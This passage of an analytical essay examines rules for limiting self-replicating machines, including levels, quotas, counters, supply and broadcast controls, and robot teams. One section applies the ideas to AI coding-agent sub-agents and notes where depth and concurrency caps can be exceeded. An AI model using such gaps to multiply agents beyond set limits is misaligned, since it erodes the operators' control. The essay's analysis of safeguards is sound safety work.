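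The rule makes little difference at first. Without a level limit, the machines in existence at time t would be rt generations from the first machine on average. While rt is well below n, the rule allows most of these machines anyway. For example, if each machine builds one machine a month, the average after 12 months is 12 generations. If the first machine has level 20, the rule prevents only the machines beyond generation 20, which would be about 1% of the total.

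The rule starts to slow growth substantially when rt is about equal to n. For a first machine of level 20, this happens after 20 months, when there are already about 271 million machines, 56% of the number there would be without the limit. The gap then widens quickly. After 40 months, the limit has reduced the number of machines by a factor of 2,700, but there are still about 87 trillion.

Growth slows much earlier when the first machine has a lower level. If it has level 10, rt reaches n after ten months, when there are about 12,800 machines. If it has level 5, rt reaches n after five months, when there are about 91. Designers who want the rule to restrain growth should therefore use as few levels as the work allows, although the number of machines can still become large later.

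Faster builders produce large numbers sooner. Suppose a level-2 factory builds one robot a month, but each robot builds 100 carts a month, since carts are simpler. After t months there are 1 × 100 × t²/2 carts. After a year there are 12 robots and 7,200 carts, compared with 72 carts if each robot also built only one machine a month. The rates at each step multiply, so a fast builder near the bottom raises the final number by as much as a fast builder near the top.

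### Large numbers from few divisions in blood

The human body produces blood in a similar way. A small number of blood stem cells divide to produce progenitor cells, which divide further and specialise until they become a very large number of mature blood cells. A mature red cell doesn't divide, so it resembles a level-0 machine.

*Constrained optimization of divisional load in hierarchically organized tissues during homeostasis* uses estimates of about 100,000 stem cells, each dividing about once a year, and about 10<sup>13</sup> red cells, each lasting about 120 days. Together, the stem cells divide about 270 times a day, while the body needs about 83 billion new red cells a day. If each stem-cell division supplies one progenitor, that progenitor must give rise to about 300 million red cells, which takes about 28 doublings.

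Total blood cell production is higher, because the body also makes platelets and white cells. *Deciphering the Complexities of Adult Human Steady State and Stress-Induced Hematopoiesis* gives a total of roughly 10<sup>11</sup> to 10<sup>12</sup> cells a day, which would take 28 to 32 doublings with the same number of stem cells. It also cites an estimate that blood accounts for about 86% of the new cells a healthy young adult makes.

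Researchers disagree about how many stem cells there are, but the number has little effect on how many doublings are needed. *The dark side of stemness*, a review of the role of stem cells in blood cancers, estimates that 44,000 to 215,000 contribute to white-cell production at any moment. An older model, *Compartmental Architecture and Dynamics of Hematopoiesis*, assumed only about 400 active stem cells and a daily output of about 3.5 × 10<sup>11</sup> cells. Even those figures require only about 38 doublings. Reducing the number of stem cells by a factor of 250 adds only about eight doublings.

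Measurements of one part of the process show similar growth. *The structure of the hematopoietic system can explain chronic myeloid leukemia progression* reports that about 10<sup>10</sup> myeloblasts, an early stage of certain white cells, produce 1.5 × 10<sup>11</sup> myelocytes, a later stage, in four divisions. That is a 15-fold increase, close to the 16-fold from four perfect doublings. Models based on this figure predict 17 to 31 levels in the blood hierarchy, with the number of cells roughly doubling from one level to the next.

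Most of the cells, like most of the machines in the table, are at the lowest level. *Modeling of replicative senescence in hematopoietic development* simulates six stages of maturity, starting with 100,000 long-term stem cells and 1.5 billion mature cells. Mature cells outnumber long-term stem cells 15,000 to one and make up about 86% of the total.

The comparison with blood isn't exact, because stem cells also produce more stem cells, which the descending rule would forbid. A stem cell that divides into one stem cell and one progenitor can stand for a factory that remains after building a robot. But *Compartmental Architecture* notes that some cells further down the hierarchy also renew themselves, and this has no counterpart under the rule. Blood still shows how few steps it takes to produce enormous numbers, even though the body regulates production and continually loses old cells, which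 keeps the total roughly steady.

### What a limit of 50 doublings allows

The simulation of blood-cell development also limits each cell to 50 divisions. This is close to the Hayflick limit for human cells, which telomeres help to set and which Ellery gives as 50 ± 10 divisions. Fifty doublings of one cell can produce 2<sup>50</sup> cells, or about 10<sup>15</sup>. That is roughly 50 times the number of red cells in an adult, which *The dark side of stemness* gives as 2 to 3 × 10<sup>13</sup>.

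Every ten doublings multiply the number of cells by about a thousand, so the range of ±10 changes the total by a factor of about a million, from 10<sup>12</sup> cells after 40 doublings to 10<sup>18</sup> after 60. Ellery cites 80 to 90 divisions for cells from newborns and 20 to 30 for cells from elderly people. Twenty doublings give about a million cells, while 90 give about 10<sup>27</sup>. Ellery notes that cells usually stop dividing long before they reach the theoretical total.

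Unlike the descending rule, the Hayflick limit also restricts numbers. When a cell divides, both resulting cells have fewer divisions left, so a cell with 50 divisions left can never lead to more than 2<sup>50</sup> cells. Under the descending rule, only the new machine has to be at a lower level. The builder keeps its level and may build again, so the rule sets no maximum on the number of machines that even a level-1 factory can build.

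## Further conditions that would limit the number of machines

Under the descending rule, the number of machines has no maximum because a builder may keep building. The most direct remedy is a build quota, which limits how many machines one machine may build in its lifetime. Freitas and Merkle point out that neither a limit on generations nor a limit on the number of offspring is a complete safeguard without the other.

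Without levels, a quota doesn't limit the total number of machines, because the generations never run out. If every machine may build two others, successive generations can contain 2, 4, 8 and 16 machines, and so on, without any machine exceeding its quota. Even a quota of one would allow an endless line of machines, each building the next.

### Build quotas

Suppose the first machine has level n and no machine may build more than b others. Generation 1 then has at most b machines, generation 2 at most b², and generation n, the last, at most b<sup>n</sup>. If b is greater than 1, the total is at most

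1 + b + b² + … + b<sup>n</sup> = (b<sup>n+1</sup> − 1)/(b − 1)

A level-2 factory with a quota of 10 can therefore lead to at most 111 machines, including itself.

With a quota of 1,000 and a first machine of level 3, the rule and the quota together still allow 1,001,001,001 machines. Lowering the first machine's level by one reduces this maximum more than halving the quota does. A quota of 500 reduces it to about 125 million, while keeping the quota at 1,000 and starting at level 2 reduces it to about one million.

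Designers can also set a different quota for each level. If a factory may build 10 robots and each robot may build 100 carts, the total is at most 1 + 10 + 1,000 = 1,011 machines.

The quota has to cover the machine's whole life, because a factory that may build ten carts in each batch can always start another batch. It also has to apply to each machine individually. Freitas and Merkle mention the lifetime reproductive ratio, which is the number of offspring a machine can be expected to have, but limiting this average is not enough. In a large population, an average of ten is compatible with one machine that builds a million.

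Every builder also needs a working counter. In the example with a billion machines, about a million are builders. If even one counter stops counting, its builder has no quota, and the total no longer has a maximum.

### Limited working lives

If machines wear out, their working life acts as a quota on how many machines each can build. A builder that makes r machines a year for L years builds rL machines, so b = rL. If each builder makes 12 machines a year for ten years, b is 120, and with a first machine of level 5 the total is at most about 25.1 billion.

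That is the number of machines ever built, not the number in existence at once. If level-0 machines also last ten years and every builder works at a steady pace, the number of level-0 machines peaks at about 13.7 billion after 30 years. The last one is built after 50 years, and no machines are left after 60. To start again, people would have to build a new level-5 machine.

This maximum depends on the building rate and the working life, both of which engineers usually try to raise. Doubling either would multiply the total by about 32, to about 800 billion.

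Repair can remove the limit. Ellery notes that bacteria and similar organisms can propagate indefinitely if they continuously repair themselves, and expects that reliable manufacturing, testing and recycling of parts would make a machine's risk of failure rise more slowly with age than an animal's. If robots replace each part of a factory as it wears out, the factory has no fixed working life, even if nobody builds a second one.

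An expiry date is more dependable than wear. Freitas and Merkle describe an internal clock that permanently disables a machine's ability to replicate after a fixed time, and compare it to the robots in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, which were designed to die after 20 years. They also suggest a counter that cuts the power line after a fixed number of copies. The counter is better for limiting numbers, because with only an expiry date, a machine that builds faster can make more copies.

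### Builders that lose a level each time they build

Designers could also make the builder lose a level each time it builds. A level-3 machine would build a level-2 machine and drop to level 2. Each of those two can then do the same, which makes four machines at level 1 and then eight at level 0, where building stops.

Let T(n) be the largest population that a level-n machine can lead to, including itself. After its first act of building there are two machines of level n − 1 at most, so

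T(n) = 2 × T(n − 1), with T(0) = 1

and therefore T(n) = 2<sup>n</sup>. This is the same doubling that sets the Hayflick limit for cells.

If a machine also loses a level each time it builds another, a level-10 machine can build only ten machines before it reaches level 0. This limits the total far more than a fixed quota of ten would, because each new machine starts with only the levels its parent has left. With ten levels, a fixed quota of ten would allow about 11 billion machines, but if builders lose levels, there can be only 1,024.

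The drawback is that a level no longer describes a kind of machine. A level-2 factory would have to stop after two products, even if it still worked well. To let it build 1,000 carts, designers would have to start it at level 1,000 or higher, which would raise the maximum number of machines to at least 2<sup>1,000</sup>, or about 10<sup>301</sup>. Requiring all the carts to be level 0 would bring the maximum back to 1,001.

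### Ellery's counter

Ellery's telomere counter reduces the parent's allowance in this way. The machine would store its instructions in magnetic core memory, an array of small magnetic rings that each hold one bit. A tail of blank cells would lead into the array, with one cell for each remaining replication cycle. At the start of a cycle, the machine would remove a cell from its own tail. It would then assemble blank hardware for its offspring, with a tail of the same reduced length, and copy its instructions across. Ellery considers physically removing a cell more robust than lowering a number in software.

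The parent's tail has to get shorter too, because a machine, unlike a dividing cell, survives its own replication. If only the offspring's tail got shorter, the parent could keep replicating forever.

If each machine has r offspring per cycle, one machine becomes 1 + r machines with equally short tails. After i cycles, the population is

P = (1 + r)<sup>i</sup>

With one offspring per cycle, this is the 2<sup>n</sup> limit. Ellery proposes two offspring per cycle and calculates that 13 cycles would limit the population to 1.5 million, which is roughly right, since 3<sup>13</sup> is 1,594,323.

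Ellery also says that 24 cycles would produce 424 billion machines, enough to colonise the Galaxy. This doesn't match the formula, because 3<sup>24</sup> is only about 282 billion. It does match the sum

1 + 3 + 9 + … + 3<sup>24</sup> = (3<sup>25</sup> − 1)/2 = 423,644,304,721

The sum probably comes from *To evolve or not to evolve*, an earlier paper by Ellery and A. E. Eiben, which adds up (1 + r)<sup>i</sup> over all the cycles. (Their sum starts at 3 instead of 1, which makes no visible difference here.) This counts every machine built before the last cycle more than once, because the population after 24 cycles already includes those from all the earlier cycles. The mistake is on the cautious side, since it overstates the maximum by half.

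The number of offspring per cycle is a more serious problem. Ellery considers the design reliable for one offspring, but to produce two, the machine needs a second counter, such as a toggle switch, to stop it after the second copy. Ellery warns that replication could become uncontrolled if this counter fails.

If the second counter broke, the tails would still get shorter from one generation to the next, so every lineage would still end. But a machine stuck in one cycle could keep making offspring without shortening its own tail any further. The only remaining protection would be the descending rule, which limits the number of generations but not the number of machines.

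As a last defence, Ellery suggests storing in the machine's memory a computer virus that activates if the machine begins a third copy in one cycle. The virus would change the connections in the neural networks so that they could do little except output their own settings. Ellery considered setting all the connections to zero instead, but worried that tiny metal whiskers might grow across the gaps and reconnect the circuits. The virus helps only if whatever detects the third copy doesn't fail along with the counter.

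Ellery proposed this design but did not build it. A simpler version would allow only one offspring per cycle and need no second counter. By Ellery's figures, it would take 20 or 21 cycles instead of 13 to reach 1.5 million machines. That seems a small delay to accept for removing the part most likely to cause runaway growth.

### Builders that are used up

A builder that drops a level has the same effect on the population as one that disappears and leaves an extra lower-level machine in its place. More generally, building could use up the builder and leave behind any finite number of lower-level machines. The Emptier-Filler game works this way, and its balls always run out.

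Another way to prove this is a method that the computer scientists Nachum Dershowitz and Zohar Manna introduced in 1979 to show that computer programs stop. It ranks whole populations instead of single machines, and treats each population as a multiset, which is a collection in which repeats count. For example, {1, 1, 0} stands for two level-1 machines and one level-0 machine. One multiset is lower than another if you can get it from the other by removing at least one member and adding any finite number of members, each lower than something you removed.

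For example, a level-2 machine might turn into three level-1 machines, which then turn into level-0 machines one at a time:

{2} → {1, 1, 1} → {1, 1, 0, 0} → {1, 0, 0, 0} → {0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0}

The number of machines goes from one to eight, but each multiset is lower than the one before. One population is lower than another if it has fewer machines at the highest level where their counts differ. Three level-1 machines, or even three million, therefore rank below one level-2 machine.

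Dershowitz and Manna proved that if levels can't descend forever, multisets of levels can't either. Building must therefore stop.

The proof fails under the ordinary descending rule because the builder still exists after it builds something. A level-2 factory that builds a robot turns {2} into {2, 1}, which is higher, and the factory can keep building robots forever.

Even when building must stop, the levels don't limit the number of machines, because the level-2 machine could have turned into a million level-1 machines instead of three. If designers also limit each machine to building b others, a first machine of level n can lead to a population of at most b<sup>n</sup>. With this quota, using up the builders lowers the maximum only slightly, because almost all the machines are at level 0. For a quota of 1,000 and a first machine of level 3, the maximum falls from 1,001,001,001 to one billion.

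Requiring builders to make new machines from their own parts would help more. A 100-tonne factory could then become at most 100,000 one-kilogram machines, however many levels there were.

### Parts and work that only people supply

Counters rely on the machines themselves, but people can instead control something the machines need from outside. If every new machine needs a part that only people can make, and people supply S of those parts, the machines can build at most S more machines. This limit doesn't depend on levels, so it would work even for machines that copy themselves.

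Freitas and Merkle call this a vitamin architecture, because the machine depends on outside parts as animals depend on vitamins in food. By their formula, if machines can make a share C of what they need, each tonne of outside supplies supports 1/(1 − C) tonnes of production. One tonne supports 10 tonnes at 90% self-sufficiency and 100 tonnes at 99%. Outside supplies therefore limit production less as the machines make more of what they need, and stop limiting it when the machines can make everything.

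*To evolve or not to evolve* proposes two such limits for factories on the Moon. The first is the supply of sodium and chlorine, which are scarce there and would come from Earth as salt. The second is the supply of materials from asteroid debris, including tungsten, nickel and cobalt, which would come from a central store near the Moon's south pole. Without either supply, the factories could not make magnets for motors, among other things. Ellery and Eiben acknowledge that the salt limit would not work on Mars and that central stores could become bottlenecks as the number of machines grows. Ellery later noted that neither limit would suit a probe travelling between stars, because it has no central store to depend on.

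Some current robots have a limit like this because they can't yet make their own parts. Science News Explores' *How to prevent the robot replication apocalypse* describes robots at MIT that assemble other robots from ready-made pieces. A computer program decides how many robots to build, without a person controlling each step. Hod Lipson, a roboticist at Columbia University, says runaway replication isn't a concern because people have to make the pieces, though he expects robots might eventually make their own. If so, ordinary progress would remove this limit unless somebody deliberately kept it.

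Cutting off supplies also takes time to work. Machines can keep building until they use up their stocks, and existing machines can keep operating.

People could also keep one step of the work for themselves. Sitaker (2016), in *Approaches to limiting self-replication*, suggests having a person carry buckets of finished parts to the assembly robot, or install a fuse in each finished robot. A worker who can install one fuse a minute would add at most 480 robots in an eight-hour day, no matter how many were waiting. The population could still grow without limit, but only in proportion to the hours that people work.

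The step has to be one that machines can't do. A robot could insert a fuse, as in the NASA team's example, so a fuse is a poor choice unless people control the supply of fuses. A secret code for each new robot would be harder for the other robots to replace.

### Instructions from a central transmitter

People can also limit the number of machines by withholding building instructions. In a broadcast architecture, machines carry no blueprints and receive each instruction from a central transmitter. Freitas and Merkle explain that building stops when the broadcasts stop. A person could therefore halt every builder at once without having to find them.

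The number of broadcasts also limits the number of machines. If each complete broadcast lets every machine build one more, the population can at most double with each broadcast. After k broadcasts there are at most 2<sup>k</sup> machines for each original one, even if they all copy themselves. Starting from one machine, ten broadcasts would allow 1,024 machines and 30 would allow about a billion, so operators still have to decide when to stop broadcasting.

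Living cells partly work this way. The nucleus sends out chemical messages, and separate structures called ribosomes use them to build proteins. Freitas and Merkle cite an experiment that blocked one kind of message and reduced production of the corresponding protein by 98%. In self-copying machines, a block that left 2% of production running would slow their growth without ending it.

The machine must therefore stop whenever it loses the signal, rather than wait for an order to stop. Freitas and Merkle quote the rules of BattleBots, a televised robot-fighting contest, which require each robot to cut power to its movement and weapons within one second if the transmitter stops sending a signal.

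The weakness of broadcasting instructions is that a machine could record and replay them. Sitaker notes that engineers first proposed broadcasting partly to save space in the robot, but that by 2016 even a cheap hobby computer had a gigabyte of memory. Designers can no longer assume that a full-size robot lacks room for its own blueprint. Freitas and Merkle report that guidelines nanotechnology researchers drew up around 2000 recommend encrypting instructions and making devices depend on broadcasts. Encryption helps only if the machine can't store the decrypted instructions.

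### Limits on AI sub-agents

Software already uses limits like these on a small scale. In many AI coding tools, a language model can start sub-agents, separate runs of a model that each take on part of its task. Willison (2026), a software developer, noted in March that coding agents now widely support sub-agents. If sub-agents can start their own sub-agents, the nesting depth is the number of generations.

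Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, part of the documentation for its coding tool Claude Code, describes limits on both depth and number. By default, sub-agents can extend three layers below the main conversation, and starting another one fails if 20 are already running. Sub-agents at the deepest layer normally don't receive the tool for starting others, so they are like level-0 machines. This restriction is purely one of permission, because a user-defined nested sub-agent runs by default on the same model as the one that started it.

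But Anthropic sets no limit on the total number of sub-agents in a session. When one finishes, another can take its place, so the total can keep rising as it does in the cart factory. The number running can also exceed the limit of 20, because resuming a finished sub-agent doesn't trigger the check and the limit doesn't apply in a setting called ultracode.

OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication*, the documentation for an open-source agent program, describes a separate limit for each agent. By default, agents can nest five deep, and each can have at most five active children. This is a build quota with b = 5 and n = 5, except that it counts only the children active at the time. The formula gives a maximum of 3,906 active agents, including the main one, which is almost 200 times as many as a limit of 20 in total would allow. Raising the limit on children to 20, the highest setting,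 would increase the maximum to 3,368,421, though another setting limits how many of each agent's children run at the same time.

OpenAI's *Subagents*, the documentation for its coding tool Codex as of June 2026, gives stricter defaults of one layer of sub-agents and six open threads. Codex then started sub-agents only when a user asked, but by September, ChatGPT at its "Ultra" setting could delegate work to sub-agents without being asked. The limits matter more when a person no longer decides whether to start each batch of sub-agents.

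A shared budget comes closer to limiting the total number of machines. *Codex CLI v0.142 Delegation Modes and Token Budgets* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a Codex setting that gives all the sub-agents one budget of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. When they use up the budget, the software stops the work. If the budget were 100,000 tokens and every sub-agent used at least 5,000, there could be no more than 20 sub-agents, however they were nested.

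### What the descending rule adds once numbers are capped

A maximum on the total number of machines, if people can enforce it, keeps that number finite without levels, and so does a limited supply of parts. Quotas and expiry dates apply to each machine separately, so they limit the total only if the number of generations is also limited.

A level is much easier to check than a total. To check whether a machine obeyed the descending rule, an inspector needs only the levels of one parent and one child. To check a quota, the inspector has to find all the children of one parent, including any that have left the site. To check a total, the inspector has to count the whole population, which may be spread over a large area or partly out of contact.

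Even an accurate count can go out of date before builders act on it. Suppose the maximum is one million and there are 999,999 machines. If 500 distant builders read that figure at the same moment and each builds one more, the population exceeds the maximum by 499. A central office could prevent this by approving each machine in advance, but the builders would have to stay in contact with it. To stop their lunar machines from pooling computing power, Ellery and Eiben propose letting them receive messages but not send them, which would also prevent them from reporting what they had built.

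Designers could limit the total number of machines without a central count by giving the first machine a fixed number of permits. It might start with 1,000, use one for each machine it built, and pass some of the rest to that machine. If every later machine followed the same rule, the total could never exceed 1,001, including the first. The limit would fail if a parent could pass on permits without losing them, so an inspector would need to know how many the parent had before and after, as well as how many the child received.

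Levels also help if a cap fails. Suppose a cap of 10,000 machines stops working, and every builder makes one machine at the end of each month. After 20 months, a single self-copying machine would have grown into a population of 1,048,576, and a single level-5 machine into a population of 21,700. After 40 months, the populations would be about 1.1 trillion and 760,099. Both pass the cap, but the descending rule gives people much more time to notice and respond.

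OpenAI limits the number of open threads in Codex, but gives a related reason for also keeping the nesting depth low. A broad instruction to delegate can cause sub-agents to repeatedly start more sub-agents, and the thread limit doesn't remove the extra cost or make the result easier to predict.

A cap on numbers also doesn't limit evolution. If people allowed only 10,000 machines at a time but let new machines replace old ones, the population could continue for thousands of generations without exceeding the cap. Copying errors could build up, and selection could act on them. The descending rule would end every lineage after a few generations, after which people would have to supply new machines at the highest level.

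## What a level measures and how the ranking can fail

A limit on generations is only as reliable as the levels it uses. Designers can easily rank a factory above a robot and a robot above a cart, but with most machines they would first have to decide what a level measures. It could be the number of further generations a machine can start, or how much the machine can do.

If a machine's level is the number of further generations it can produce, as with generation rank, the limit on generations is true by definition. A level-2 machine cannot have three generations of descendants, because it would then be level 3. But generation rank does not measure danger. A toaster and an armed drone are both level 0 because neither can build anything, while a harmless toy press that stamps out ever smaller presses might be level 5.

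If a machine's level measures how much it can do, the level is relevant to danger, because an armed drone ranks above a toaster. But this definition doesn't guarantee that the generations end. They end only if every machine builds something less capable than itself, and someone has to enforce that rule, because von Neumann's design showed that a machine can build something more capable.

People who confuse the two meanings may assume that a machine with few possible descendants is harmless or that a simple machine can't multiply.

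### Two nanofactories

An example from J. Storrs Hall in Foresight Institute's *Self-replicating machines and risk* shows how much the two meanings can differ. It concerns nanofactories, hypothetical factories that would build products from molecules.

An acetylene factory turns acetylene gas from canisters into tiny standard bricks called nanoblocks, then puts the nanoblocks together. A block factory takes in cassettes of ready-made nanoblocks and only puts them together. Hall guesses that the block factory would have about 10% of the acetylene factory's functions. A customer would hardly notice the difference, because both factories make the same range of products, and the canisters and cassettes cost about the same.

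The block factory could probably copy itself, because it only assembles nanoblocks and a designer has a good chance of making the whole machine out of them. The acetylene factory can build a block factory but not another acetylene factory. Its lowest stages are fixed machinery for making nanoblocks, and Hall estimates that a version that could also build that machinery would need about 100 times as much mechanism.

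So only the simpler machine copies itself, though the other is more capable. Hall argues that the acetylene factory would do more for a government that got hold of one of the two and wanted to develop full nanotechnology. Hall concludes that self-replication is "essentially worthless" for judging the risk of accidents or abuse.

The example supports this conclusion better for abuse than for accidents. Neither factory can run away while people control its supplies, but if cassettes were lying around in large numbers, a factory's ability to copy itself would matter a great deal. Self-replication is a poor guide to what someone could do with a stolen machine, but still a good guide to how fast machines can multiply once the supplies exist. Hall's percentages are also guesses about machines nobody has built.

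Ranking these factories by how many further generations they can produce gives odd results. If cassettes are available, the block factory can have endless generations of descendants. So can the acetylene factory, because it can build a block factory that then copies itself. Both therefore have the highest possible rank, although one does a tenth of what the other does. If people supply only acetylene, and no nanoblocks leave the acetylene factory, that factory can have one generation of descendants and the block factory can have none. The ranks change with the supplies, even though the machines are the same.

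Suppose designers instead rank by capability, with the acetylene factory at level 2 and the block factory at level 1. An inspector who watches the acetylene factory sees it build only lower-level machines, as the rule requires. But if the block factories it builds can copy themselves, the levels along the lineage are 2, 1, 1, 1 and so on without end.

The descending rule forbids that copying too, but someone has to enforce it on the block factory, the machine better suited to copying. The designers couldn't do this by leaving out a part, because the block factory is made of the same nanoblocks as its other products. They would have to control its instructions instead.

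### Machines that build each other

A ranking also fails if type A machines build type B machines and type B machines build type A machines, because each type would have to rank above the other.

Sitaker proposes this arrangement, which he calls alternation of generations, as a safety measure. Neither type is well suited to building its own kind, so operators can run the As to get as many Bs as they like, or the reverse, and the numbers grow only at a steady rate. Exponential growth requires As to build Bs while Bs build As, with both sets of instructions and all the materials present.

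This is true of a single batch, but not of repeated ones. Suppose each machine builds one machine a month, and operators switch between the two kinds of building every ten months, starting with a single A. After ten months there are 10 Bs, which build 100 As over the next ten. There are 1,121 machines altogether after 30 months and 11,321 after 40. The population still grows exponentially, by about tenfold every ten months. This is far slower than running both kinds of building all the time, which would double the population monthly and give about 1.1 trillion machines after 40 months. The protection comes from the operators' control over the switch.

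Engineers have good reasons to want such cycles. *Towards cyclic fabrication systems for modular robotics and rapid manufacturing* (Moses, Yamaguchi and Chirikjian, 2009) defines a cyclic fabrication system as a network of materials, tools and processes that can produce all or most of its own components. Moses and colleagues built several pieces of one, including a manipulator that handles the same type of module it is made of, and an electric motor made largely from raw materials. They intended the complete system to replicate itself, but tested only parts of it in these experiments.

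*Cyclic fabrication systems* (Sitaker, 2020) gives an example from casting. A pewter mould can shape wax, a steel mould can shape pewter, and a mould of greensand (sand with a little wet clay) can shape steel. No mould can shape molten greensand, but a worker can pack it around a wax pattern at room temperature. The four materials therefore form a cycle in which each shapes the next, as in rock-paper-scissors, and they have no ranking.

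A cycle can also multiply tools quickly. According to Sitaker, one steel cutting tool can shape hundreds of brass electrodes, and each electrode can shape hundreds of pieces of steel by wearing them away with electric sparks. If each figure is 200 and the pieces of steel are cutting tools, one steel tool leads to 40,000 in one cycle. The process also needs insulating materials and electronic controls, which this cycle doesn't produce.

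Designers can fix this by forbidding cycles. They can list which kinds of machine may build which others, and reject any list in which a kind could lead back to itself, either directly or through other kinds. If there are finitely many kinds and no cycles, they can always give each kind a whole-number level above the levels of the kinds it may build.

An exact definition of a self-replicating system makes the drawbacks of this repair easier to see. In *Architectural Considerations for Self-replicating Manufacturing Systems*, Hall draws each kind of machine as a point, with an arrow from each builder to whatever it builds. The system self-replicates if every point has an arrow coming from a point within the system, so no single machine has to copy itself.

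Every such system contains a cycle if it has finitely many kinds of machine. From any kind, we can go back to a kind that builds it, then to a kind that builds that one, and so on without end. Because there are only finitely many kinds, one must eventually repeat, and the steps between its two appearances form a cycle.

A ban on cycles therefore rules out every system that can replace all of its own machines. Besides limiting growth, the ban would make a factory on the Moon run down as its highest-level machines wore out, unless people sent new ones. The ban matters less when the missing item is small and cheap. Sitaker notes that RepRap 3D printers, which are meant to print many of their own parts, can't print their own nozzles, because a nozzle must stay solid at temperatures that melt the plastic. Buying a nozzle for each new printer is a small burden, but having to import a lunar base's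 main factory would remove most of the reason to build things on the Moon.

### Teams that build above their level

A robot that can't build a factory alone may be able to build one with help. Hall's design study gives an extreme example, again for hypothetical molecular machines. It describes a simple robot arm that follows broadcast instructions and a complex factory with about 100 specialised assembly lines. A single arm would take more than 600 years to build the factory atom by atom, but a team of 131,072 arms could do it in 42 hours.

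A year-long test of one arm could miss the threat that many arms pose to the ranking, because one arm would finish less than 0.2% of the factory in that time. In Hall's plan, the arms reach the necessary number by copying themselves for about 20 days. The descending rule would forbid this copying, but it would allow a higher-level machine to build 131,072 arms.

Hall calculates that the finished factory could reproduce itself in two milliseconds, compared with about 28 hours for an arm. Hall also considers a series of designs, each 5.8 times as complex as the one before and twice as fast to copy. Each design would copy itself for two generations and then build one machine of the next design. Because each stage takes half as long as the last, the entire series would take about a week and a half, however many designs it contained. In practice, materials, energy and above all the time needed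 to invent the designs would limit the series. The series runs in the opposite direction to the descending rule, and it shows why an engineer might want lower machines to build higher ones.

Requiring a product to be at a lower level than every one of its builders would forbid such a team from building the factory. But this rule is hard to enforce if each robot contributes only one part. An inspector watching a single robot sees it do something harmless, like fitting a bracket, and no robot has obviously built the factory.

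Designers could treat a team as a single machine with its own level. Gitik, whose theory treats sets of machines as builders, draws a graph with one point for every possible set and an arrow wherever one set can produce another. Each added machine doubles the number of points, so ten machines form 1,024 possible sets, counting the empty one, and 50 form about 10<sup>15</sup>.

Gitik wants to find the cheapest seed, a group of robots that can build a whole space colony, so that people have less to launch. If some robots in a team can always stand idle, a large team can do anything that a smaller one can. Designers checking for safety can therefore ask one question about each level instead of examining every set of robots: could any number of machines at or below this level, working together, build a machine at this level or above? Each question may be very hard to answer.

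If the answer is yes, ranking the team can turn a rule about generations into a strict limit on numbers. Suppose a level-2 factory builds level-1 robots, and any three robots can together build another level-2 factory. The three robots must then count as a level-3 machine. Whichever machine adds the third robot has built that level-3 machine, so the factory may build only two robots and loses most of its usefulness.

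The other option is to make cooperation harder, for instance by giving robots no means of communicating or by keeping their work sites apart. This would also prevent them from cooperating on ordinary work such as lifting a beam.

### The MIT assembler robots

Robots at MIT that crawl over the structures they assemble show how hard it can be to say who built a machine. Science News Explores reports that in Amira Abdel-Rahman's version, a program tells each robot whether to work on the structure, build a copy of itself or build a bigger robot.

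Smith, Abdel-Rahman and Gershenfeld explain in *Self-Reconfigurable Robots for Collaborative Discrete Lattice Assembly* that weak magnetic joints prevented the earlier version from reproducing. Their own version, presented in 2024, uses solder joints that the robot can melt and let cool, which takes about six minutes per joint. Each robot has eight modules: two grippers, two wrists and four elbows. A person handed the modules one at a time to one robot, which stacked them into a second robot.

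The second robot helped with its own construction. After each new module arrived, it ran its heating circuit to solder the joint. Near the end, the first robot could no longer reach the place for the next module, so the second robot bent to bring that place within reach, then moved out of the way while the first fetched another module.

A rule that a product must be lower than all its builders fails in this case, because the second robot helped build itself and can't be lower than itself. Designers would have to decide when a pile of modules becomes a machine, and treat everything after that as a change to an existing machine.

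Building larger robots remains an idea. The 2024 paper includes computer images of a robot that carries eight building blocks, and of two ordinary robots that hold nine blocks between them and act temporarily as one larger robot. In the second design, the two robots would form the larger machine just by taking hold of the same load, without building anything.

The hardware is also still unreliable. In a walking test, 7.1% of the 2024 robot's attempts failed, mostly because it couldn't detect that a step had gone wrong.

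A newer robot from the same laboratory is better at construction work but hasn't yet built another robot. In *Hierarchical Discrete Lattice Assembly* (Smith, Kyaw and colleagues, 2025), two of these robots, called MILAbots, assembled a small bench that could hold two people. They had to place the two backrest blocks at the same moment to avoid colliding. The descending rule wouldn't apply to a bench, because it isn't a machine, but robots could assemble a machine with the same kind of teamwork. The designers want a MILAbot to be able to assemble more MILAbots eventually. For now, people make the blocks and feed them to the robots by hand.

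### Upgrades after construction

The proof that generations run out assumes that a machine keeps the level it had when it was built. The MIT robots' reversible joints make that assumption doubtful. Suppose designers rank a robot without its second gripper at level 0, because it can't pick up parts. A level-1 robot is allowed to build it. If another robot later solders on the missing gripper, the level-0 machine becomes the equal of its builder, even though every machine was built at a permitted level.

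The extra parts could come from other machines. Gitik's theory allows robots to take apart a machine that has finished its work and use it as material. Low-level robots could then salvage a broken-down factory for motors and other parts that only a factory can make.

New software can have the same effect without any new parts. The 2024 MIT robot gets its commands over Wi-Fi from a central computer and uses the same basic movements to assemble a beam or another robot. It picks up whatever a person has put at the feeding point, turns and sets it down. With different instructions and supplies, a robot that builds beams can build its equal, and an inspector who examined only its body would find no difference.

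Software also spreads more easily than grippers, which someone has to fit to each machine separately. If a million carts had arms, one faulty update could turn them all into builders overnight. A machine that learns from experience could gain new abilities without an update.

The strictest remedy is to make each machine's level permanent. Designers would have to freeze the machine's abilities as well as its label, because the abilities could otherwise outgrow the label. They would have to lock the software and seal the joints, and then nobody could correct a fault in the brakes without replacing the whole machine. They would also have to allow the replacement of worn parts but somehow exclude parts that add abilities.

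Designers could instead give every machine the highest level it could reach with any software its body could run. This would be safe, but few general-purpose robots would get a useful level. The MIT robot can already assemble its equal given the right modules, so no whole-number level would be high enough for it.

A more flexible repair is to treat an upgrade as the construction of a new machine. The machine or person that performs the upgrade counts as the builder, and a machine may only upgrade another to a level below its own. A level-3 factory could then turn a level-0 cart into a level-2 machine, but two level-1 robots couldn't raise each other to level 2. The proof still works, because the upgraded machine starts a new lineage at least one level below the machine that upgraded it. People could still install whatever they liked, since the rule applies only to machines.

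This allows ordinary maintenance, but someone has to assess the effect of every change. A software patch that improves a robot's grip might also let it assemble motors, and its designers might not notice.

### Whether one scale is possible

Assigning levels by capability requires designers to say which of two machines is more capable, but often neither is. For example, the MIT team tried two arrangements of the same eight modules. One reaches higher, and the other has a wider choice of diagonal movements.

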